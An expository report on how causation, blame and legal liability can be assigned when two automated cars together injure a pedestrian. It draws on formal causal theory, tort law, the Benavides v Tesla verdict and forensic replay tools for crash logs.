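Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues kept the duties pairwise to avoid conflicts between them. If a car had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead. Under RSS, a car can satisfy all its duties by working out the limit that each neighbour places on its acceleration and obeying the strictest. They prove that if every car does this, no collisions occur. With working brakes, the street scene fits the proof, because A's duty is to brake.

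The proof does not cover failed brakes, because RSS concerns the decisions of a system whose hardware and software work. Breakdowns belong to a separate branch of engineering called functional safety. B has no duty to slow down for A, and A may not move into B's lane while B is alongside. A can therefore hit the pedestrian even if both cars fulfil every duty they still can.

### Accidents between others

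Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, object to the pairwise duties. They argue from everyday experience that drivers can be at fault for accidents between other people. A driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into that one. A driver who darts across two lanes may startle a neighbour into hitting someone else. RSS holds neither the braking driver nor the darting driver responsible for the collision.

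They make the objection precise with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In their system, a car *sees to* an outcome if it is actively responsible for it in the sense defined earlier, meaning that its own choice made the outcome certain. Write $[\alpha : \varphi]$ for "car $\alpha$ sees to it that $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ is an accident between two others. A car refrains from this if it sees to it that it does not see to $\varphi$. On their reading, RSS permits a car to refrain from refraining. But in this logic,

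$$[\alpha : \neg[\alpha : \neg[\alpha : \varphi]]] \equiv [\alpha : \varphi],$$

so refraining from refraining is the same as doing. RSS would then permit a car to bring about accidents between others.

This applies to B only when A's brakes have failed, because B's holding does not make the collision certain if A can still brake. The criticism therefore applies exactly where RSS leaves the pedestrian unprotected. It fits Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's own traffic examples less well, since a driver who brakes repeatedly does not make a crash certain, and a person can ordinarily be said to facilitate an accident without guaranteeing it. They also leave out the rule about avoiding accidents, which they consider too vague to formalise, although that rule would most naturally cover B.

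### What the current standard fixes

RSS has influenced an industry standard, but not as a rule for assigning blame. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE (2022) published standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios for the safety models inside automated driving systems. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reported that the standard's drafters drew on RSS among other research, and that the standard favours no particular technology. IEEE issued a guide to applying the assumptions in April 2025, and in May 2026 it announced an amendment that covers more scenarios and kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026).

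RSS relies heavily on assumptions of this kind. The value of $b_f$, for example, is an assumption about how hard the car ahead might brake. If it were infinite, every car would have to treat the one ahead as a stationary object, and traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set such values, because they determine what a driver may assume about others. For B, the relevant assumption is whether a car beside it might swerve to avoid a pedestrian. If that is reasonably foreseeable, a designer has to allow for it. Failure to do so would be evidence of fault, but would not by itself show that B had to give way.

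### What the pedestrian was owed

An analyst can also bring norms into a causal model by adding a *default*, which represents what normally happens or ought to happen. The analyst then compares the actual event with the default.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) measure praise against a default action, which is typically to do nothing. They do so because if Bob does nothing and Tom lives, it would be strange to praise Bob for not shooting Tom, even though he could have.

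Taking the default action can also excuse an agent. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson under which an agent that takes the default action harms nobody. Under this definition, B harmed nobody by keeping its lane if that was the default. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who properly prescribes the recommended drug still harms the patient if it sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness.

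Their own definition attaches the default to the victim. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 for the person affected, and the default utility $d$ is the level that this person could reasonably expect. An action harms the person if

1. the utility of the outcome is lower than $d$, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses Halpern's 2015 version of the HP definition. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person worse off. The default explains why withholding a tip can harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

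A pedestrian can surely expect not to be run over. Let being unhurt have utility 1, which is also the default, and being hit utility 0. At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, both cars harmed the pedestrian, because A could have prevented the injury by braking and B by yielding. The default does not distinguish between the cars, because it represents what the pedestrian was owed but not who owed it. By the same test, a bystander who could have shouted a warning in time would also have harmed the pedestrian.

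B's operator might answer that B merely failed to help. Beckers and colleagues distinguish failing to help from harming with an example in which Batman considers giving Robin some golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is no worse off than he could expect, so Batman did not harm him. Reaching the same conclusion about B would require a default utility of 0, as if the pedestrian had no claim to be unhurt.

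The distinction between harm and strict harm is more useful when A's brakes have failed. Beckers and colleagues illustrate it with an automated car that will crash into a stationary car within 8 seconds. The automated car is designed to give Bob, the driver, 10 seconds to take over. Because there isn't enough time, it steers into the safety fence and injures him. The steering harmed Bob because, if we hold fixed that his car never hit the stationary one, he would have been unhurt without it. But it did not strictly harm him, because driving on would in fact have injured him more. Bob insists that he could have driven around the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as one of the car's options, the steering did strictly harm him.

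A's swerve at (swerve, hold) with failed brakes has the same structure if it turns a full impact, with utility 0, into a glancing blow, with utility 0.5. If we hold fixed that there was no full impact, the pedestrian would have been unhurt had A kept on. The swerve was therefore a harm, but not a strict one, because keeping on would actually have led to the full impact. B's holding was a strict harm, since yielding would have left the pedestrian unhurt. B's choice is therefore the one to examine under both the strict-harm and but-for tests, though A's manoeuvre still counts as having injured someone.

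### What each car expected

Duties and defaults do not depend on what a particular car knew, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* depends on the probabilities an agent assigned to the possible outcomes before it acted. It measures how much the agent's action increased the chance of harm compared with an alternative, and is lower if the alternative would have been more burdensome. Friedenberg and Halpern's formula for group blame extends this measure.

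Suppose the brakes work and A thinks there is a 0.9 chance that B will yield. If A swerves, the chance of a hit is 0.1, and if A brakes, it is 0. Ignoring costs, A's degree of blame for swerving is therefore 0.1.

Suppose B thinks A will brake with probability 0.8, swerve with probability 0.15 and keep on with probability 0.05. If B holds, A hits the pedestrian unless it brakes, so the chance of a hit is 0.2. If B yields, A hits the pedestrian only if it keeps on, so the chance is 0.05. B's degree for holding is the difference, 0.15.

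B is then more to blame than A, the reverse of the result under RSS. Each car's move mattered only if the other car did its part, so A's degree of blame is the probability it assigned to B holding, and B's is the probability it assigned to A swerving. A's degree is lower because, by its own estimate, its choice was less likely to matter.

Costs can reverse the order again. If braking costs A 1 unit more than swerving, yielding costs B 5 more than holding because a lorry is close behind, and $N = 10$, then the earlier figures give A a degree of $0.1 \times 9/10 = 0.09$ and B a degree of $0.15 \times 5/10 = 0.075$. These numbers are too close to give a firm basis for singling out either car. The result is much clearer if A keeps going when it could have braked, because that raises the chance of a hit from 0 to 1.

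Using the cars' own estimates, as these results do, would reward a manufacturer for building an overconfident car. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner see the same problem with a drunk driver who thinks an accident unlikely, and with a doctor who never reads a drug's warnings. In such cases, they recommend using the probabilities that the agent *should* have had. If cars in B's position open a gap in time only half the time, and A's designers could have known this, A's degree for swerving is 0.5 before costs. If B should have detected that A's brakes had failed, braking is ruled out, and B's estimates for A's other two options rise proportionally to 0.75 for swerving and 0.25 for keeping on. A hit is then certain if B holds and has a probability of 0.25 if B yields, so B's degree rises from 0.15 to 0.75.

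### Expecting to be a cause

The degree of blameworthiness does not depend on whether an action was a cause. B's 0.15 is the same at (keep on, hold) with working brakes, where B's holding made no difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend it as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention. Beckers combines cause and knowledge in one definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action was a CNESS cause and it believed that some alternative

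1. would have made the outcome less likely, or
2. would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, both cars meet the first condition, so both are responsible. The second condition matters when each car predicts a collision whatever it does. Suppose A's brakes have failed, A assigns probability 1 to B holding, and B assigns probability 1 to A keeping on. By its own estimate, neither car can change the outcome, so both have a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers considers a similar result unacceptable for a firing squad in which each member knows that the others will shoot. Under his second condition, A is responsible for keeping on because a swerve would not have been a cause of the collision. In the simple model without the blocking variable $Q$, B is responsible for holding for the same reason.

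Beckers ranks the second condition lower because of a case in which the two conflict. Two assassins each control a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on one switch, and turns on the other to make sure. This raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but it also lowers the chance that the second assassin's choice will be a cause from 0.6 to 0.4, because of how the detonators are wired. An assassin should not be able to escape responsibility by making the explosion certain, so the probability of the outcome has to come first.

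Beckers calculates a degree of responsibility by adding the two differences in probability, with a weight $\alpha$ on the difference in the chance of being a cause. In the worked example, A would be a cause only if B held, and B would be a cause only if A swerved. A's degree is therefore $0.1 + 0.1\alpha$ and B's is $0.15 + 0.15\alpha$, so B's is higher whatever the weight.

When both actions are necessary for a harm, this measure assigns more responsibility to the party that acted unusually, because it could expect the other party to take the other necessary action. When either action alone is enough, it assigns more to the party that acted as usual, because that party could expect the other not to cause the harm. Beckers notes that Kirfel and Lagnado found both patterns in experiments on how people assign responsibility. At (keep on, hold) with failed brakes, A would therefore bear more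 responsibility if everyone expected B to yield and A to keep on.

### Knowing that there was a way out

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) strengthen the guarantee test by counting an agent as blameable only if it also knew which action would have prevented the harm.

In their example, a self-driving truck loses its brakes as it approaches a junction where it should give way to a car. It flashes its lights and broadcasts its exact speed by radio. The car's human driver sees the lights but has no receiver. She knows that either slowing down or speeding up will avoid the truck, but not which. She slows down, and they collide. She could have prevented the collision, but she is not blameable because she did not know how. If the car drives itself and receives the radio signal, it can identify speeding up as the way to avoid the truck, so it is blameable if it slows down.

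Formally, the preventive action must work in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. If A knows that its brakes work, the verdicts match those of the guarantee test, with A blameable in all three harmful profiles and B in none. The verdicts change if A commits to swerving and announces this by radio early enough, because B then knows that yielding is enough to prevent the collision.

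Under this requirement, even slight doubt can excuse A. If A cannot rule out brake failure, no action works in every situation it considers possible, so it is not blameable even if the brakes were fine and it never tried them. The degree of blameworthiness handles such doubt better. If A assigns a 1 per cent chance to brake failure, braking carries a 0.01 chance of a hit and swerving a 0.1 chance, so A's degree for swerving falls only from 0.1 to 0.09. Naumov and Tao's rule would also favour a car built without a radio, unless one counts what the car should have known as well as what it knew.

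### How people blame two drivers

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge crashes that either of two drivers could have prevented. Both drivers were in the same car, where the main driver steered and the second could override a mistake. In the "missed intervention" story, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second did not step in, and the pedestrian died. As in the (swerve, hold) case with working brakes, a different choice by either driver would have prevented the collision.

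In the first study, 786 US residents read about one of four pairings of human and machine. They rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how far each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the averages of the two ratings for each pairing:

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
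|---|---|---|---|
| human | human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| human | machine | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| machine | human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| machine | machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

When a human and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the machine about 17 points less than the human, after adjustment for which driver acted last. The gap was 17.5 points in a second study, which had 382 participants in its shared-control groups. For the same failure, those in the second study gave a machine driving alone a blame rating of 75.6, compared with 59.5 as main driver and 48.5 as second driver alongside a human. Some later studies found smaller gaps, of 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and of 10.7 and 2.6 points in two others with 375 and 2,000 participants.

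The pair of machines most closely matches two automated cars, and participants did not single out either one. The two ratings add up to 136, so people were not dividing a fixed 100 points between the drivers. In this respect their answers are closer to the degree of responsibility, which can be high for both cars, than to the Shapley value. Having the last opportunity to act made little consistent difference across the five studies. It lowered a driver's rating by 6.8 points in the second study and changed it by less than 2 points in the others. These results give little support to the last clear chance doctrine as a description of how people ordinarily judge.

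A mistake by only one driver had a much larger effect. In a "bad intervention" story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second steered into a pedestrian. In the first study, the driver who erred received 81 to 87 points and the other 16 to 22, whether they were humans or machines. If people think A made a mistake by not braking while B drove normally by keeping its lane, they will probably blame A far more. If they think B should have made room, the ratings may be nearly even. However, the studies concerned two drivers with assigned roles in one car. A second driver whose job is to correct errors has a clearer duty to act than a car in the next lane.

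The participants answered in 2017, when few of them could have ridden in a driverless car, so people may no longer blame machines less than human drivers. Awad and colleagues could not explain the difference in blame. Participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of machines were not the reason. In the 2018 version, Awad and colleagues also report no significant difference between ratings of blame and causation. So when people without legal training say which driver caused a death, their answer may already include a judgement about who was at fault.

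## What the law does when both vehicles are causes

A court must treat cause and fault as separate questions because an injured person who proves only one usually loses. It must also decide how much money is owed, so it cannot stop at finding that both cars caused the collision.

### The questions a court asks

In a common-law negligence claim, the pedestrian must prove three things about each defendant: that the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the injury, that the injury falls within the scope of liability, and that the conduct breached a duty of care. Lawyers often start with breach, but if any of the three is missing, the claim against that defendant fails. If more than one defendant meets all three, the court apportions the loss between them.

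The usual test for factual cause is the but-for test, which the Restatement (Third) of Torts adopts. The Restatement is a summary of US injury law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts can choose to follow it. The Restatement also recognises that a harm has multiple factual causes.

Negligence law partly settles which alternatives count. The natural comparison is with careful driving, so if A's brakes worked, the court asks what would have happened had A braked. This tests whether the harm depended on the breach. Suppose B's operating permit had expired the day before. The collision may have depended on B's presence, but not on the expired permit, since a car with a valid permit would have taken up the same space. According to Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts sometimes refuse liability for this reason, but not consistently.

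The Restatement uses "scope of liability" for what most courts call proximate cause. Moore finds no crisp definition of it, only a collection of formulas, such as the requirements that the cause not be too remote and that the harm be foreseeable. Lawyers disagree about whether these formulas describe facts or policy. Under one of the more definite rules, a later human act can break the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm, but the act must be independent and voluntary, and usually intentional or reckless.

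In the (swerve, hold) case, this rule is unlikely to help either operator. The two cars acted at the same moment, so neither act came later, and a planner's misjudgement is more like carelessness than intent. Careless driving is dangerous because it can injure pedestrians, so the harm was also foreseeable. The scope of liability would matter more if, for example, lightning struck the ambulance on the way to hospital.

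The cars differ most on breach. If A could brake and didn't, its side has little defense. B's side can argue that B kept to its lane and had no duty to rescue anyone. The pedestrian's lawyer would reply that B was blocking A's way out. Moore reports that courts often impose liability for blocking a rescue, but treat other cases of double prevention like omissions. Even if a court accepts that B's staying in its lane was a cause, it still has to decide whether a careful driver would have made room.

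### The six collisions in court

Suppose that A should have braked if it could, and otherwise should have tried to swerve. The result then depends on whether B should have yielded:

| A's brakes | What happened | Factual causes | Liable if B was entitled to hold | Liable if B should have yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | (swerve, hold) | A and B | A | **A and B** |
| work | (keep on, hold) | A | A | A |
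| work | (keep on, yield) | A | A | A |
| failed | (swerve, hold) | B | **neither** | B |
| failed | (keep on, hold) | A and B, by a special rule | A, perhaps | **A and B** |
| failed | (keep on, yield) | A | A | A |

B's duty changes the result in only three rows. In the second row, B may have driven badly, but A would have hit the pedestrian anyway.

In the fourth row, if B was entitled to hold its place, the pedestrian has no claim based on either car's driving. The obvious remaining defendant is whoever made or maintained the brakes. But the but-for test for that claim depends on whether A would have used working brakes. In the first row, A's brakes worked and it swerved anyway. If A's planner would have done the same here, repairing the brakes would not have saved the pedestrian.

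### When each failure was enough

In the (keep on, hold) case with failed brakes, neither car's move was a but-for cause. US law has a special rule for this situation. Under section 27 of the Restatement, an act counts as a factual cause if, without the other act, it alone would have caused the harm at the same time (quoted in Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 2022). The rule comes from *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case in which a railway's fire merged with another fire before reaching the claimant's property.

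If B had not held, it would have left a gap, and A's keeping on instead of using that gap would have been a but-for cause. If A had swerved instead of keeping on, B's holding would have blocked the swerve and so would have been a but-for cause. Both are therefore causes under Section 27, as they are under NESS and CNESS in the simple model.

The same profile is less straightforward when the brakes work. A's keeping on is already a but-for cause. Whether B's holding would have been a cause "in the absence of" A's act depends on what A would have done instead. B's holding would have been decisive if A had swerved, but would have made no difference if A had braked. Careful driving meant braking, so the better reading is that B was not a cause. Moore describes the decided cases as inconsistent on situations where one factor was sufficient and a smaller one was neither sufficient nor necessary.

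Moore's survey also casts doubt on simply applying section 27 when the brakes have failed. Courts hold both wrongdoers liable when each one's *action* was enough for the harm, but they mostly hold neither liable when each one's *omission* was enough, or in cases of two double preventions. A's operator would therefore describe A's conduct as a failure to swerve, and B's operator would describe B's as a failure to yield. The pedestrian's lawyer would describe both as driving, which is an action. The choice of description could decide whether anyone pays, even though, as David Fischer observes, lawyers often treat cause in fact as untouched by policy.

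If B was entitled to hold its place, A's failure coincided with a cause that involved no wrongdoing. Section 27 can still count A's failure as a factual cause, but it leaves the division of damages to other rules. Sebok (2024) explains that when both causes are wrongful, Section 27 treats the wrong as complete. According to Sebok's *Damages*, a later part of the Restatement, on remedies, then makes both parties liable for all or part of the damages. This approach fits the overdetermined collision only if both A and B should have acted differently.

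States word the test for causation differently. Older Restatements allowed courts to ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, partly to deal with cases like the two fires. The third Restatement dropped this test. Garmisa (2021) reported that the highest court in Massachusetts found the reasons for dropping it persuasive and chose but-for as the standard for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Florida courts still use "substantial factor" alongside but-for.

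### One bill and two payers

Suppose a court finds both cars' sides liable in the (swerve, hold) case with working brakes. It sets the pedestrian's damages at $1 million and assigns 70 per cent of the responsibility to A's side and 30 per cent to B's.

Under *joint and several liability*, the pedestrian can collect the whole $1 million from either side, though not twice. If B's side pays it all, it can then claim $700,000 from A's side, which is called *contribution*. Under *several liability*, each side owes only its own share, so the pedestrian has to collect $700,000 from A's side and $300,000 from B's.

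The difference matters most when one side cannot pay. Some states mix the two rules. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for non-economic ones, such as pain. If $600,000 of the damages are economic, B's side can owe up to $600,000 plus 30 per cent of the other $400,000, or $720,000.

| Rule | Most that A's side can owe | Most that B's side can owe | Pedestrian receives if A's side cannot pay |
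|---|---|---|---|
| joint and several | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| several | $700,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| California's mixture | $880,000 | $720,000 | $720,000 |

Joint and several liability resembles the degree of responsibility, since each party is liable to the pedestrian for the whole harm. Contribution, which divides that liability between the parties, is closer to the Shapley value. But courts also compare fault, so they do not divide the damages equally just because both choices were necessary. Moore lists the strength of the causal connection as one factor alongside fault. In England and Wales, courts must order whatever contribution is just and equitable under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, given each party's responsibility for the damage.

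An even split of liability is therefore possible but not the default. If A had a clear duty to brake and B's duty to make room was doubtful, a court could reasonably assign far more than half to A's side.

### Who answers for each car

How the pedestrian can claim against a company or insurer that can pay depends on the country, and in some places the pedestrian does not have to answer one of the questions above.

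In the United States, state law governs most injury claims. The pedestrian could sue the operator of a driverless taxi for negligence, or the taxi's maker for a defective product. Florida has two main tests for a defective design: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Florida's traffic code also treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, but the pedestrian would still have to work out which company to sue.

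Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, predicted in 2020 that people would sue makers even when their vehicles had not started the crash. An automated car can detect and avoid more than a human driver can, so a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that the car should have avoided it. That argument applies to B, because its sensors cover the next lane and its maker may have advertised that coverage.

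Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person injured in Great Britain can claim directly against the insurer of an automated vehicle that wholly or partly caused the accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. After paying, the insurer can recover money from others who are liable for the accident, such as the car's maker.

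At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, B's side is not liable in an ordinary negligence claim if B was entitled to keep its lane. Under the 2018 Act, liability depends on whether B partly caused the accident, and under the but-for test it did. B's insurer might then owe the pedestrian full damages even though B drove impeccably. A court could avoid this result by reading "caused" to exclude a car that merely stayed where it was entitled to be. Whether B's holding was a cause could therefore become the main issue under the Act, whereas in negligence a court can often avoid that question by finding no breach.

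These provisions came into force in April 2021, but they cover only vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the full approval system. It requires a company to take responsibility for how each approved vehicle drives, and bases the safety standard on careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the 2024 Act fully working in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services before then. For a vehicle outside the scheme, the pedestrian would still rely on negligence and product liability.

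**European Union.** A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it covers no car on the road in the first days of that month. The 1985 directive still governs those cars and requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

The new directive treats software as a product and eases the claimant's burden of proof. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The maker can rebut either presumption.

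These presumptions fill gaps in the evidence but do not change what counts as a cause. At (keep on, hold) with working brakes, a court might presume that a defect in B's yielding software caused the collision. B's maker could rebut this by showing that A would have hit the pedestrian even if B had yielded. That defence fails at (swerve, hold). Under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce a maker's liability, so B's maker could not reduce what it owes the pedestrian by pointing to A. If both makers are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, and the one that pays can seek recovery from the other.

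### *Benavides v Tesla*

The best-known American verdict on shared responsibility for a crash involving driving software concerns only one car using such software. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee used the accelerator to reach 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

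The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee of them or brake. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking. They agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so.

Tesla argued that McGee was therefore the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom refused to decide the case on that basis before trial, explaining that an injury can have several proximate causes so long as each is substantial. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla let them use it on roads it was not intended for. A rule based only on the last clear chance would have favoured Tesla, but the court did not clear the company just because McGee was in a better position to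 avoid the crash at the end.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Reuters (2025) put the compensatory damages at $129 million and Tesla's share at about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News. He was not a defendant and will not pay his share under the verdict. Florida generally applies several liability in negligence cases, so the plaintiffs cannot collect the other $86.4 million from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed most or all of it, depending on how the court treated the settlement.

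The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, almost five times its compensatory share. Punitive damages punish conduct rather than divide a loss, so a party with a third of the responsibility can owe most of the money. Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or at least reduce both awards. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the regional federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

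Wright believes that the jury was right to find both causes, and separates three failures:

- McGee did not watch the road and brake. This was a but-for cause if watching would have given him time to stop.
- Tesla's design did not make the car stop for an obstruction when the driver was pressing the accelerator. This was a but-for cause.
- Tesla's design did not make the driver keep his eyes on the road. This was a but-for cause only if McGee, while looking, would have noticed the danger and braked in time.

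The evidence for the first claim is strong. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, he would have covered that distance in about 11 seconds. That much time also supports the last part of the third claim, but not the assumption that better monitoring would have kept his eyes on the road. The plaintiffs' expert on this point, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have handled his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

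Wright states the second claim without a condition, but it depends heavily on which alternative design the car is compared with. A car that stopped for the Tahoe whatever the driver did would have prevented the deadly impact. But Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have done this at that speed, and Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane might make cars brake for nonexistent threats and cause collisions behind them. These objections are mostly about whether Tesla should have built such a car, and they do not show that the missing function made no difference.

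### From one car to two

On Wright's reading, the Florida crash resembles (swerve, hold) with working brakes, because a change by either party would have prevented it. A court can find both responsible, and one party's larger share does not excuse the other. The jury split responsibility 67 to 33, so two necessary failures need not receive equal shares. If A and B had different operators, a Florida jury divided responsibility in the same way, and one operator settled early or went bankrupt, the pedestrian might collect only part of the award from the other.

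The arguments about fault apply much less well to two driverless cars. McGee had a duty to supervise the car he was in, and the plaintiffs accused Tesla of designing a system that made him worse at it. B has no duty to supervise A, and its maker did nothing to make A less attentive. The jury would also have no reckless human to whom it could assign two-thirds of the responsibility. Jurors would have to compare two designs, probably by relying on rival experts with access to different companies' software.

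No published judgment or settlement appears to have divided liability between two automated vehicles for an injury to someone else. The early settlements that Marchant and Bazzi describe each involved only one automated vehicle. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms. General Motors settled with Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who collided with one of its self-driving cars in San Francisco in 2017. The car had started to change lanes, then returned to its own lane as Nilsson came up from behind. The police blamed only Nilsson in their report, but his lawyer said the case had been resolved to his satisfaction.

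Settlements like these leave no ruling on cause, and two operators could settle a collision like the one on this street just as quietly. If one company owned both cars, it would pay both shares and would not need to negotiate the split.

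## Establishing from crash records what would have happened

The tests for causation all start from a table of outcomes like the one for A and B. After a real collision, an investigator has only two logs and perhaps some video and marks on the road, which show at most the one combination of moves that took place. The investigator has to reconstruct the outcomes of the other combinations.

### From two logs to a replay

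Suppose A swerved, B held its place, and A's brakes worked. The investigator first has to plot both cars' paths on the same map, using the same clock. At 50 km/h, if the cars' clocks differ by just a tenth of a second, one car will be plotted 1.4 metres out of position relative to the other.

The result also depends on the moment at which the replay departs from the record. In the earlier timing example, B's last chance to prevent the collision came 2.3 seconds before impact and A's came 1.2 seconds before, so a replay that starts 2 seconds before impact is too late to show what B could have done. Running the replay from several moments and reporting all the results is safer than picking one.

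The investigator then changes one car's action and lets the other car's software react. This requires the software version that was on the car on the day of the crash, and sensor readings for a scene that never occurred, which a simulator has to generate. If the simulated pedestrian is easier to detect than the real one was, the software will drive better in the replay than it would have on the street.

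Finally, some inputs are uncertain. Say the pedestrian was 17 metres ahead when A could have braked, and A's brakes could have slowed it at anything from 6 to 8 m/s², each rate being equally likely. After the 0.2-second delay, A has 14.2 metres left, so to stop in time it needs at least

$$\frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 14.2} \approx 6.8 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

About 61 per cent of the possible braking rates are high enough. If the pedestrian was 16 metres ahead, A needs to brake at 7.3 m/s², and only about 35 per cent of the possible rates are high enough. An error of one metre in the reconstruction can therefore reverse the finding on whether braking would probably have worked.

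Neither log is enough alone, and some questions need the software as well:

| Question | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| Did A's brakes respond to a command? | yes | only how A moved |
| Where was B? | A's estimate | B's own position |
| Did B's system detect the pedestrian? | no | yes |
| Did B's system predict A's swerve? | no | yes, if it stored its predictions |
| Would A have used a gap? | only with A's software | no |
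| Would B have yielded to an earlier signal from A? | no | only with B's software |

### Questioning the software

A replay tests one scene at a time. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called soid that covers many scenes in one question. It translates a program's decision logic into a formula, and a solver checks whether any set of values satisfies it. The investigator picks a critical moment from the log and relaxes some of the recorded facts, for example by letting another car's position vary within a range. The investigator can then ask whether the car *might* have acted differently in at least one of these scenes, or whether it *would* have acted the same way in all of them.

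The test case was a simulated crash at a junction. A car without right of way pulled out because an approaching car was signalling a turn, but the approaching car went straight. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the decision model. The "standard" one lost reward for crashing, the "impatient" one gained reward only for speed, and the "pathological" one gained reward for crashing. All three pulled out, so the recorded action did not distinguish them.

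The solver found that a different turn signal could have kept the standard car waiting, but not the impatient or pathological car. When the other car's position could also vary, the impatient car still always pulled out, while the pathological one sometimes waited. The solver took about 8 seconds to answer questions about the signal, and two to five minutes for questions with a range of positions.

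An investigator could use soid to find out whether A would have moved into a gap, or whether anything A did could have made B yield. But soid can only show what a program would have decided. It does not model the physics needed to determine whether the pedestrian would then have been safe. It also assumes that the program is deterministic and that the log and code come from the real event. It does not yet support deep neural networks, which many driving systems use.

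### What counts as the same collision

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, June 2026) applies the theory of actual causation to crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. The method removes obstacles and reruns the simulation. An explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that still produces the crash when the others are gone.

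The method needs a definition of the same outcome, because a car that avoids the original crash when an obstacle is removed may hit something else further on. If any crash counts as the same outcome, the method may return obstacles that explain a different crash. Defining the outcome as the car's exact path is too strict, since almost every removal changes the path and the method can't show which obstacles mattered. Elimelech and colleagues leave the choice to the user, and in their own tests they treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle.

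The harm to the pedestrian can be described as contact, serious injury or death, and whether a car caused it can depend on which description is used. Suppose A could have started braking no earlier than 0.8 seconds before impact. If it was travelling at 50 km/h, braking would have slowed it to about 31 km/h, but it would still have hit the pedestrian. Its failure to brake then is not a but-for cause of the contact, though it may well be a but-for cause of the death. Investigators should therefore choose how to describe the harm before they run the replays, so that neither side can pick the description that suits it afterwards.

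Elimelech and colleagues tested 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles. With 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A second method first used 200 random runs to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility and then searched the most likely combinations. It took 399 runs and found equally small explanations. With 6 obstacles, however, the second method took more runs than trying every combination, 237 instead of 64.

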